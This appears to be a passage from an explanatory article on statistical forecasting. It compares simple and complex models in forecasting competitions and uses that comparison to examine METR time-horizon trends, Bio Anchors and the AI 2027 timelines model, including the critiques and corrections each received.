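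Equal weights were also tested on petrol prices, using four variables. With 24 months of data, they did about as well as a fitted regression for forecasts up to six months ahead. With 60 or 108 months, the regression was better. These results are consistent with Graefe's election results, because fitted weights only become reliable when there are enough past cases for each variable.

### The Makridakis competitions

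Makridakis's competitions are a better test than a review of published papers, because everyone forecasts the same data without seeing the answers. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that simple methods and averages did about as well as sophisticated ones in the first three competitions. The third, M3, used 3,003 series. The Theta method, which is close to exponential smoothing with a constant drift added, won with an average error of about 13%, compared with 15.5% for a forecast of no change apart from the seasons. A neural network was 3.4% less accurate than exponential smoothing with a fading trend.

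The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series. The winning entry, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. But the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge reported that machine-learning methods used without a statistical method did worse than standard statistical methods. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 combined several forecasts.

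Machine learning then won M5 in 2020. Competitors had to forecast Walmart's daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, as well as totals by store, department and other groupings, making 42,840 series in all. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that the leading entries mostly used gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The winner averaged several such models and had about 22% less error than the best benchmark, again exponential smoothing. But only about one team in thirteen beat that benchmark, so using a complex method did not guarantee a better forecast.

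In the M6 forecasting competition (2022–2023), teams forecast how 100 shares and funds would rank against each other over the next four weeks. The benchmark gave each asset an equal chance of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. Only 23% of teams beat it, and the best team's error was about 2% lower than the benchmark's. Investors trade on any reliable pattern in share prices until it disappears, so even a very flexible model has little to learn.

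Complex methods won M4 and M5 partly because competitors could learn from many series at once. In Smyl's entry, each series had its own smoothing parameters, but large groups of series shared the neural network. This "cross-learning" reduces the error added by estimating an extra parameter. In the earlier example with 13 measurements of an AI ability, a forecaster could estimate the trend's curvature with a standard error of 0.07. If 100 series had the same curvature and independent noise, the standard error would fall to 0.007. Estimating the curvature would then improve the forecast even if the true curvature were only a tenth as large as it would need to be with a single series.

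Training one model on many series only works if the series share a pattern. The same weekends and public holidays affect sales of products in the same shops, and Walmart also supplied data on prices and promotions. The M4 series were much less alike, and the improvement over the benchmark was smaller.

### Large models with priors

Some statisticians think it is a mistake to simplify a model just because data are limited. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, reportedly said that a model should be as big as an elephant. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), Radford Neal accepted that a simple model sometimes outperforms a complex one, but he thought the right response was to build another complex model that includes whatever made the simple one perform well.

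To keep a large model from overfitting, they would rely on priors. A prior is a probability distribution that the forecaster gives a parameter before looking at the data. Suppose the prior for a trend's curvature is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimate from the data has standard error s. The best estimate is then a fraction of what the data alone suggest:

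curvature to use = estimated curvature · τ² / (τ² + s²)

If τ is zero, the forecast is a straight line, so leaving curvature out is the same as using a prior that no data could change. If τ is very large, the forecaster keeps almost all of the estimated curvature.

The squared error in the curvature, averaged over the prior, is τ²s² / (τ² + s²). This is smaller than both s², the error from keeping the full estimate, and τ², the error from dropping the term. Halving the estimated curvature, which helped in the example with 13 measurements, is best if τ equals the standard error of 0.07.

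The larger model predicts better if the prior is right. But if τ is 0.35 and the trend is straight, the forecaster keeps 96% of the estimated curvature, all of which is noise, and predicts almost as badly as someone with no prior.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote in a 2004 blog post, *Against parsimony*, that he had never seen a good general justification for preferring fewer parameters. He often uses simple models because they take less effort to fit and understand, but he doesn't think this makes them better. If extra parameters bring in more information, he would rather have them.

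Gelman's position is convincing when there are data to correct a poor prior. When someone sets the parameters of an AI timeline model by judgement, no data correct the priors, and the priors determine the forecast. Savage's advice is then hard to follow safely, because each extra parameter requires another good guess.

### More parameters than data

Dubova and colleagues describe a pattern from recent machine learning work that complicates the usual account of overfitting. In this pattern, known as double descent, adding parameters first makes predictions worse and then better. In their illustration, the true curve is a cubic. A straight line is too simple to fit it, and a polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly as it passes through noisy points, but a cubic and a polynomial of degree 1,000 both predict well.

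A model with more parameters than data points can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the fitting procedure determines which fit is used. If the data require only that two parameters add up to 2, then 10 and −8 fit as well as 1 and 1. Common procedures tend to produce small values like 1 and 1, which give smoother curves. Regularisation is the statistical term for any technique, including priors, that restrains a flexible model. Here the fitting procedure itself restrains the model, without anyone having asked for a simpler one.

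Dubova and colleagues conclude that very flexible models can sometimes extract reliable information even from small datasets, but say it is an open question how well such models perform in entirely new settings. A forecast for several years after the last measurement applies a model to such a setting, so their conclusion offers little reassurance about using flexible models for long-range AI forecasts.

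They also object that simple models are often misspecified, meaning that no values of their parameters could reproduce the process behind the data. For example, researchers showed that LEGO sets for older children can appear more expensive, less expensive or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

A misspecified model can also lead people to collect the wrong evidence. Dubova and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which artificial scientists chose experiments to test their current theories, all of which were misspecified. These scientists learned less than those who chose experiments at random. AI researchers could make a similar mistake if they measured only the abilities that their forecasting model includes.

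Dubova and colleagues see a use for both simple and complex models, and suggest that researchers could sometimes fit a complex model first and then compress it into a simple one. Psychologists did this by using a machine-learning model to improve simpler theories, but they had about 40 million moral judgements from an online experiment, far more data than AI forecasters have.

### The "virtue of complexity" in share prices

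Economists are now arguing about an extreme case of model complexity. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou forecast the monthly return of the US stock market. They turned 15 predictors into as many as 12,000 by applying random mathematical transformations, then fitted models to periods as short as 12 months, using regularisation to keep the parameters small. Investment strategies based on these forecasts performed better as the number of parameters grew. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that larger models should do better if the regularisation is right.

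Stefan Nagel disputed the explanation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). With 12 months of data and thousands of parameters, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns. Months whose predictors resemble today's get more weight, and over such a short period these are mostly the recent months. The strategy therefore amounts to betting that recent returns will continue, with smaller bets when the predictors are volatile. This happened to be profitable in the historical data.

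To test this, Nagel applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. If the method had been learning from the data, it should have started trading on reversals, but it kept trading as if recent returns would continue and performed poorly.

Nagel's test undermines the most striking example, but it does not refute the mathematical argument, which concerns large models in general. The model in that example had thousands of parameters, yet it behaved much like a rule that fits in one sentence. Comparing it with that rule from the start would have made the source of its success clearer.

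### Where AI forecasting falls

Complex methods have done best when forecasters had plenty of data and could regularise the model well, and when the process was stable and results came in quickly. AI forecasting mostly lacks these advantages, although this depends on what is being forecast.

M5 competitors had 1,913 days of sales for each of 30,490 combinations of product and store, or about 58 million daily figures. METR has thousands of scored attempts at tasks, enough to support a somewhat flexible measure of what each AI system can do. That may be why Nguyen and Fithian got better results with a single flexible curve for all the systems. But they had only 26 points for the trend over time, one for each system.

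Forecasters could pool trends from several benchmarks, as M5 competitors did with products, but a new AI system tends to affect all the benchmarks at once, which makes pooling less useful. Pooling ten independent series would reduce the standard error of a shared parameter to 32% of its value with one series. If the noise in each pair of series had a correlation of 0.5, pooling would reduce it only to 74%.

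It is harder to judge how stability affects the choice between simple and complex models. ARIMA did well on stable series, while *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) argues for simple rules when conditions change quickly. The paper tested a rule that next week's number of flu-related doctor visits would equal the latest figure. This rule had about half the error of Google Flu Trends, which used large amounts of internet search data. AI progress could also change quickly, for instance if AI systems begin to do most AI research. But the flu rule works because it gets a new figure every week, and someone forecasting AI progress ten years ahead gets no such corrections. If the process driving AI progress changes in that time, a simple trend can fail as badly as a complex model.

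Regularisation depends on feedback too. Before M5's final round, teams could test their models on 28 days of sales that the organisers had hidden, and adjust any that did badly. Someone who sets a parameter for how much AI will speed up research has no hidden data to test it on.

M5 forecasts covered 28 days, and M6 teams got results every four weeks for almost a year. Kwa's forecast that AI will automate almost all AI research in about 2032 will take years to score and will then provide only one result. Until then, forecasters can score shorter-term predictions, such as time horizons a year ahead. A straight line might do well on those even if a more complex model is right about what happens later.

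## Extending a capability trend with few parameters

The simplest way to forecast AI capabilities is to draw a straight line through past measurements and extend it. Kwa and colleagues did this with METR's time horizons. If H is an AI system's 50% time horizon and t is its release date, their line is:

log₂ H = a + t/T

The trend line has two parameters. T is the doubling time, and a sets the height of the line. Both were fitted to 12 frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones when they came out. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025.

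The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With only 12 points and so little variation left to explain, Kwa and colleagues expected a curve with more parameters to overfit. They considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows, but it is almost identical to an ordinary exponential when its extra parameter is small. They thought that automating AI research would probably speed up the trend and that limits on computing power could slow it down, but they discussed these possibilities without adding parameters for them.

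The extended trend line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. The interval accounts for noise and the limited number of tasks and AI systems, but not for a change in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues think these last two account for most of their uncertainty.

An error in T changes the forecast date far more than an error in a. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and so needed about eight more doublings to reach a month. At 218 days each, these would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the original eight doublings would take another 4.8 years.

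### The starting date is a parameter too

Before fitting the line, a forecaster also has to choose a starting date, though people rarely count it as a parameter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, gives doubling times for three starting dates:

| Systems released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Time from 5 h 20 min to 167 h |
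|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 32 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 21 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 14 months |

The last two columns follow from the doubling times on the new tasks and a starting horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, METR's estimate on those tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Using data from 2024 onward instead of 2019 onward makes the projected date of a one-month horizon a year and a half earlier.

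METR's researchers had to make this choice when they first drew the chart. They began with systems from 2023 onwards and found a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars. When they used only the 2024 systems, the doubling time was about three months. They then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the line back to 2019.

Those few early systems have a large influence on the slope. If σ is the typical scatter around the line and t̄ is the average release date, then:

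standard error of the slope = σ / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

Systems released far from the average date contribute most to the sum of squared deviations. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the release dates of 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-2 and GPT-3 contribute two-thirds of the sum. Ten of the 15 systems came out in 2024 or later, but a line fitted to those ten alone has a standard error nearly five times as large as one fitted to all 15.

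A forecaster who uses only recent data therefore accepts more variance in return for less bias, if the trend really has changed. There is some reason to think it has. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's long-run line has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation. That implies scatter of about half a doubling, which gives the ten recent systems a standard error of about 0.33 doublings per year. METR's growth rate since 2024 was 3.4 doublings per year on the old tasks and 4.1 on the new ones, compared with 1.9 since 2019. The gap is at least four standard errors, so random scatter alone is an unlikely explanation. (This calculation is rough. It treats the errors as independent, and people chose 2024 as a starting point after seeing the data.)

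The tasks could explain part of the speed-up, because a small improvement can carry a system across the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's estimates on the new tasks rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling roughly every 80 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both well past 30 minutes, the doubling time was about 113 days. These two-point comparisons are imprecise, but growth above the flat range still looks much faster than the long-run rate.

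METR's new tasks also made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the AI systems themselves had not changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest systems.

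### What METR corrected in March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on β, the steepness parameter, which made every curve too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for the strongest systems, and removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

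The same note shows how sensitive the newest estimates are to other choices. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. A logistic curve gives failures on very easy tasks a very low probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

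Reasonable alternative curves reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the human times also matter, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The note suggests that correcting these errors might reduce the Opus 4.6 figure by 25% to 40%, but this range is very uncertain.

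These corrections matter less for a long-range forecast than the starting date does. Cutting the horizon by 20% undoes about a third of a doubling, which delays any later milestone by 63 days at the long-run rate and 29 days at the rate since 2024.

The doubling times have changed little since the correction. Dror Poleg, who keeps a dashboard of METR's results, reports about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026. But METR is running out of suitable tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the new suite as nearly saturated. METR also leaves systems with horizons above 16 hours out of its fit, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software that extends the same trend. This excludes unreliable estimates, but dropping systems because their horizons are long also tends to make growth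 look slower than it is.

### A break in the trend

Instead of discarding the older data, a forecaster can keep it and let the slope change once:

log₂ H = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)

The growth rate is b before the date τ and b + d afterwards. The break adds two parameters, d and τ, if the forecaster chooses τ by looking at the data, though people often count only d. Trying many dates and keeping the best also makes it easier to find a break in a trend that never changed. Kwa and colleagues had too few systems to tell whether the faster growth in 2024 was noise, so they recommended a formal test for a break that year as future work.

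Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a break in a separate measure, its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index draws on much more evidence than METR's tasks, but that its score has no everyday unit like hours of work. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on how the index spaces its points. Still, finding an acceleration at about the same time in both measures is better evidence than finding it in only one, although many of the same AI systems appear in both.

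If time horizons sped up by the same proportion, a seven-month doubling would shorten to a little under four months. The forecast then depends on whether the faster rate lasts, which cannot be inferred from the fitted break. Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers may have sped up growth by training AI systems to carry out long sequences of actions. They thought the speed-up could continue or be a one-time gain. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* takes the second view. It estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

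This disagreement matters even over a single year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her own software engineering forecasts, made only a month earlier, already seemed much too conservative to her.

### An S-curve

An S-curve allows for growth that eventually levels off. It needs three parameters, a ceiling c, a steepness k and a midpoint m:

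H = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The curve reaches half its ceiling at m, and each later year adds less than the one before. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for their 15 systems and got an m of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They concluded that the data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. However, Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 5 minutes is 3% of the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but 150 times the horizon of GPT-2. An S-curve fitted in minutes therefore depends mostly on the latest few systems, and can be badly wrong about the early ones while barely increasing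 its mean squared error.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also measured all the errors on the data they had used for fitting, which favours curves with more parameters. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative and did not claim it was a rigorous forecast.

Later estimates don't fit the curve well. On METR's old tasks, the horizon was 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 that August. If the curve was at half its ceiling in June, between those two releases, the ceiling must be roughly three to five hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and most of the alternative analyses in its March note gave a figure above five hours.

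A second model in the same paper is harder to rule out. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so estimates published before that date can't be used to tell the two forecasts apart.

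This model also shows how progress could look exponential for years. Suppose overall ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. Early on, each grows roughly like e^t, so the product of three grows like e^(3t). When one levels off, growth slows to e^(2t), unless a new technology replaces it. Extending METR's line then means assuming that new technologies will keep arriving in time to replace those that level off. Ge and colleagues leave others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

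### Doublings that get shorter

The timelines forecast for AI 2027 combined a faster-than-exponential curve with other parts that represented the causes of progress. On this curve, the first doubling takes a time T₀, and each later doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before. If α = 0.1, a 10-month doubling is followed by one that takes 9 months and then one that takes 8.1.

The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

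t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … + T₀(1 − α)^(n−1) = T₀ · (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so an infinite number of doublings takes only T₀/α. Solving for n and substituting it into H = H₀ · 2^n gives the whole curve:

H = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(−q), where q = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − α))

AI 2027 used a T₀ of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1. Starting in February 2025, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, in November 2028. The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/α, so it has no effect on that date. A horizon of 15 seconds in February 2025 would become infinite on the same day as a horizon of 15 hours. The date is very sensitive to α. It moves to August 2032 with α = 0.05 and to August 2027 with α = 0.15.

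An AI system could have an infinite horizon without being infinitely capable. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system's 50% horizon would be infinite by definition if it had at least a 50% chance of completing any task that human experts can, however long. They conclude that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must at some point become faster than exponential.

That argument supports some acceleration before such a system arrives, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that each doubling will take 10% less time than the one before. The end of the curve is especially hard to justify. With the AI 2027 values and a starting horizon of 15 minutes, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. The blogger titotal objected that the supply of chips, data and researchers would barely change in that time, so it is unclear what would cause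 the jump.

### Two curves that fit equally well

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal showed that two curves with three parameters each can fit the same data equally well and then diverge without limit. It is easy to construct a pair like this. Take the AI 2027 curve, with a horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, and compare it with a quadratic, where t is in years from that date:

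log₂ (H / 15 minutes) = 2.21 · t + 0.116 · t²

Over the six years before February 2025, the quadratic and the AI 2027 curve never differ by more than about 12%, far less than the uncertainty in a typical time horizon estimate. Thirty months later, the quadratic gives 19 hours and the AI 2027 curve gives about 345 hours. In November 2028, the quadratic gives about 240 hours and the AI 2027 curve is infinite.

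Akaike's criterion would not help choose between the two models, because both have three parameters and fit almost equally well. More measurements from the same six years would help only if they were precise enough to detect differences of a few per cent. The forecasts differ almost entirely because of the functional form, which the forecaster has to choose on other grounds.

In another demonstration, titotal drew six curves through METR's data, each based on a different account of how AI progress works. All six looked reasonable on the past data, but their forecasts differed widely. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar claim in its title. A close fit is therefore not enough to justify choosing a particular curve, including METR's straight line, which has fewer parameters but is still only one of the forms that fit.

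### What happened after 14.5 months

Later measurements can rule out some of these curves. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The table extends that horizon along three curves: METR's original seven-month doubling, a constant four-month doubling, and the AI 2027 curve without the extra speedup that AI 2027 predicted from AI doing research.

| Months after February 2025 | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | AI 2027 curve |
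|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 (May 2026) | 1 hour | 3.1 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 30 (August 2027) | 5 hours | 45 hours | 345 hours |
| 40 (June 2028) | 13 hours | 256 hours | about 470,000 hours |
| 45 (November 2028) | 22 hours | 610 hours | infinite |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about three times what a forecaster would have predicted by extending METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Assuming either a faster constant rate or doubling times that steadily shorten would have given almost exactly the measured horizon.

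The close match is partly luck. METR found in its March note that alternative success curves could double a recent 80% horizon, and a contributor to the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thought that such estimates currently depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Some of the apparent growth may also come from changes in METR's method. METR estimated the 15 minutes on its old tasks, with the mistaken penalty, which generally lowered 80% horizons, and the 3 hours 6 minutes on the new tasks, without the penalty.

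The length of the interval is also uncertain. METR's trend uses release dates, but the 14.5 months end on the day METR published its estimate, and METR says that measurements can take a long time to appear. If the right interval were 13 months, the four-month doubling and the AI 2027 curve would both give about 2.4 hours, so Mythos Preview would be somewhat ahead of both.

The seven-month doubling would fit only if the estimate were about three times too high, and none of these problems is likely to cause an error that large. The check can't show whether doublings are getting shorter, because the four-month doubling and the AI 2027 curve differ by about 5% in May 2026, much less than the measurement error.

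The two curves don't differ by a factor of two until about January 2027, when they give 80% horizons of roughly 13 and 28 hours. The corresponding 50% horizons would probably be several times longer. METR already marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, so it would need a suite with much longer tasks to tell them apart.

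## Adding causes: Bio Anchors and AI 2027

METR's trend line shows how fast time horizons grew during years when AI companies kept buying more chips and hiring more researchers. A forecaster needs a structural model to work out what happens if companies run short of money for ever larger training runs, or if AI systems take over some of the research that improves them.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report and the timelines model published with AI 2027 in April 2025 are two structural models that have strongly influenced forecasts of advanced AI. Critics have identified errors in both, and not all of them came from having too many parameters.

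### How Bio Anchors worked

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when a developer could afford it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced system in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

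Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take. Her main reference points, or anchors, assumed that such a system would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. The amount of training would also depend on how far ahead the system had to plan, so she made separate estimates for planning periods ranging from seconds to years. Another anchor was all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

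She then forecast how fast developers' resources would grow. Computation would get cheaper, companies would spend more on it, and better algorithms would achieve the same results with less of it. Multiplying the three growth rates gives g, the yearly growth in effective compute. If g is constant and the required amount is C, the wait is:

years from 2020 = log₁₀(C / 10²³) / log₁₀ g

Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. With Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so closing the gap at a constant rate would take 21.6 years. If C were ten times larger, it would take only 1.8 years longer. An error in g has a much bigger effect, as does an error in the doubling time in METR's trend.

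The report's median date was later than this simple calculation suggests, in the early 2050s.

### The parameter that was wrong

Most forecasters now expect such systems much sooner, between the late 2020s and the 2040s. To explain why Bio Anchors gave a later date, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 review, which compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra forecast spending and the price of computation fairly well, before most of the boom in data centres. Her estimate of total computation was somewhat low because she left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year. Epoch's figure was about 200%, meaning the same computation achieved three times as much each year.

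The table shows the effect of correcting each input, using constant growth over twelve orders of magnitude.

| Inputs | Growth in computation | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| Computation corrected | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 17.9 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 times | 3.0 times | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
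| Both corrected | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth. Crox found a similar effect in a fuller model, Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors, which lets AI speed up its own development. Davidson's extension had moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and with Epoch's numbers it gives 2030. Nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right, so this comparison is only with what forecasters now expect.

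Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the amount halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra thought progress would be slower on a transformative system, because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built, so she lowered the rate. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment caused a little under a third of the error. The rest came from relying on a task that had become easy. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

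Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. He argued that a model with many parts could depend almost entirely on one or two of them, though he thought the crucial one here was Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing, rather than algorithmic progress.

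A sensitivity analysis might not have prevented the error. Cotra discussed which parameters mattered and gave readers a tool for changing them, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for key inputs such as algorithmic progress. Alexander suggests that using ranges for these inputs would have exposed the problem. The analysis would probably have shown that algorithmic progress was important, but even the fastest rate in a range based on Cotra's evidence would have been too slow. The fastest halving time she cited was 13 months, whereas a threefold gain each year means halving in under eight.

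### Did the conclusion come first?

Alexander's explanation assumes that Cotra would have kept her other parameters the same if she had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Some critics doubt this because they think an institution can easily produce a long, sincere report full of equations that reaches a conclusion its members find acceptable. In 2020, a median in the early 2030s would have seemed extreme to many people. A forecaster who got that result might have decided that training would take more computation, or that spending would level off sooner, and ended up near 2050 anyway.

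The model left plenty of room for that. Cotra herself said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the halving times. She did publish her reasoning and her doubts about it, and by 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, but neither fact shows what she would have done with different evidence in 2020. The same uncertainty applies to any forecaster who sees a model's output before settling its parameters. Lifland has said that he tried not to fit the AI 2027 parameters to his existing beliefs but probably did so to some extent.

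Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the anchors themselves. He didn't think anyone could infer how much computation a developer would need from the amount used by a brain or by the whole of evolution. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, because researchers would have decades to find better methods if existing ones were not going to succeed until the 2050s.

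The second part of his objection is that Bio Anchors leaves out new approaches, which can only make its forecast too late. Transformative AI arrives when either existing methods or some new approach first succeeds, and that can't be later than the date for existing methods alone. Yudkowsky was therefore right that Bio Anchors was likely to be late, but Alexander thinks it was late mainly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected. This explanation depends partly on whether the training of reasoning from 2024 onwards counts as a new approach. Alexander considers it too small a change to be what Yudkowsky had in mind, while others think it is a good example.

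Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, would barely change the forecast. But averaging reduces error when the estimates are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, and there is little reason to think that computation in ancient worms measures what an AI developer needs. If the extreme anchors cancel, they lengthened the report without improving its forecast, and Cotra could have used the time she spent on them to study algorithmic progress.

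### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It uses two methods, both of which include a speed-up from AI doing AI research.

The simpler method extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons, starting from 15 minutes. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on METR's kind of task, while Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Their requirements differ by a factor of 80, yet both got a median of 2027. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland's requirement would take about 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as the model assumed in 40–45% of cases, the gap falls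 to less than eight months, and the research speed-up shrinks it further. The assumed shape of the trend therefore made their disagreement matter much less.

The speed-up follows this equation:

V = m₀ · (m₁ / m₀)^(p / P)

V is the pace of algorithmic progress relative to 2024. It starts at m₀ and reaches m₁ when the superhuman coder arrives. P is the total progress needed and p is the progress made so far, both in months of work at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, and assumed that AI would speed up only the algorithmic half. Overall progress therefore runs at (V + 1) / 2 times the 2024 pace. The simulation moves forward one day at a time, adding that day's progress to p and recalculating V, until p reaches P.

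Lifland's central values were about 1.1 for m₀ and 8.5 for m₁, and P was roughly 60 months. On the first day of the simulation, AI makes 1.05 days' worth of progress. Halfway through, V is √(1.1 · 8.5), or about 3.1, and AI makes about two days' worth of progress per day.

### Running the equation backwards

The blogger titotal tested the equation on the past by making p negative. For 2022 it gave a pace of about 0.6. If V measures how much AI tools speed up research, a value below 1 means that the tools slowed researchers down. Lifland and Jurkovic's own write-up contradicted this with Jurkovic's estimate that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster than it would have been without AI.

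The group behind AI 2027 answered in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It confirmed that the equation in the code was a mistake. Lifland had meant to write:

V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^(p / P)

In this version, people contribute a constant 1, while AI's contribution grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The table compares the two equations using Lifland's values.

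| Progress from the start (months at the 2024 pace) | V in the published code | V as intended |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

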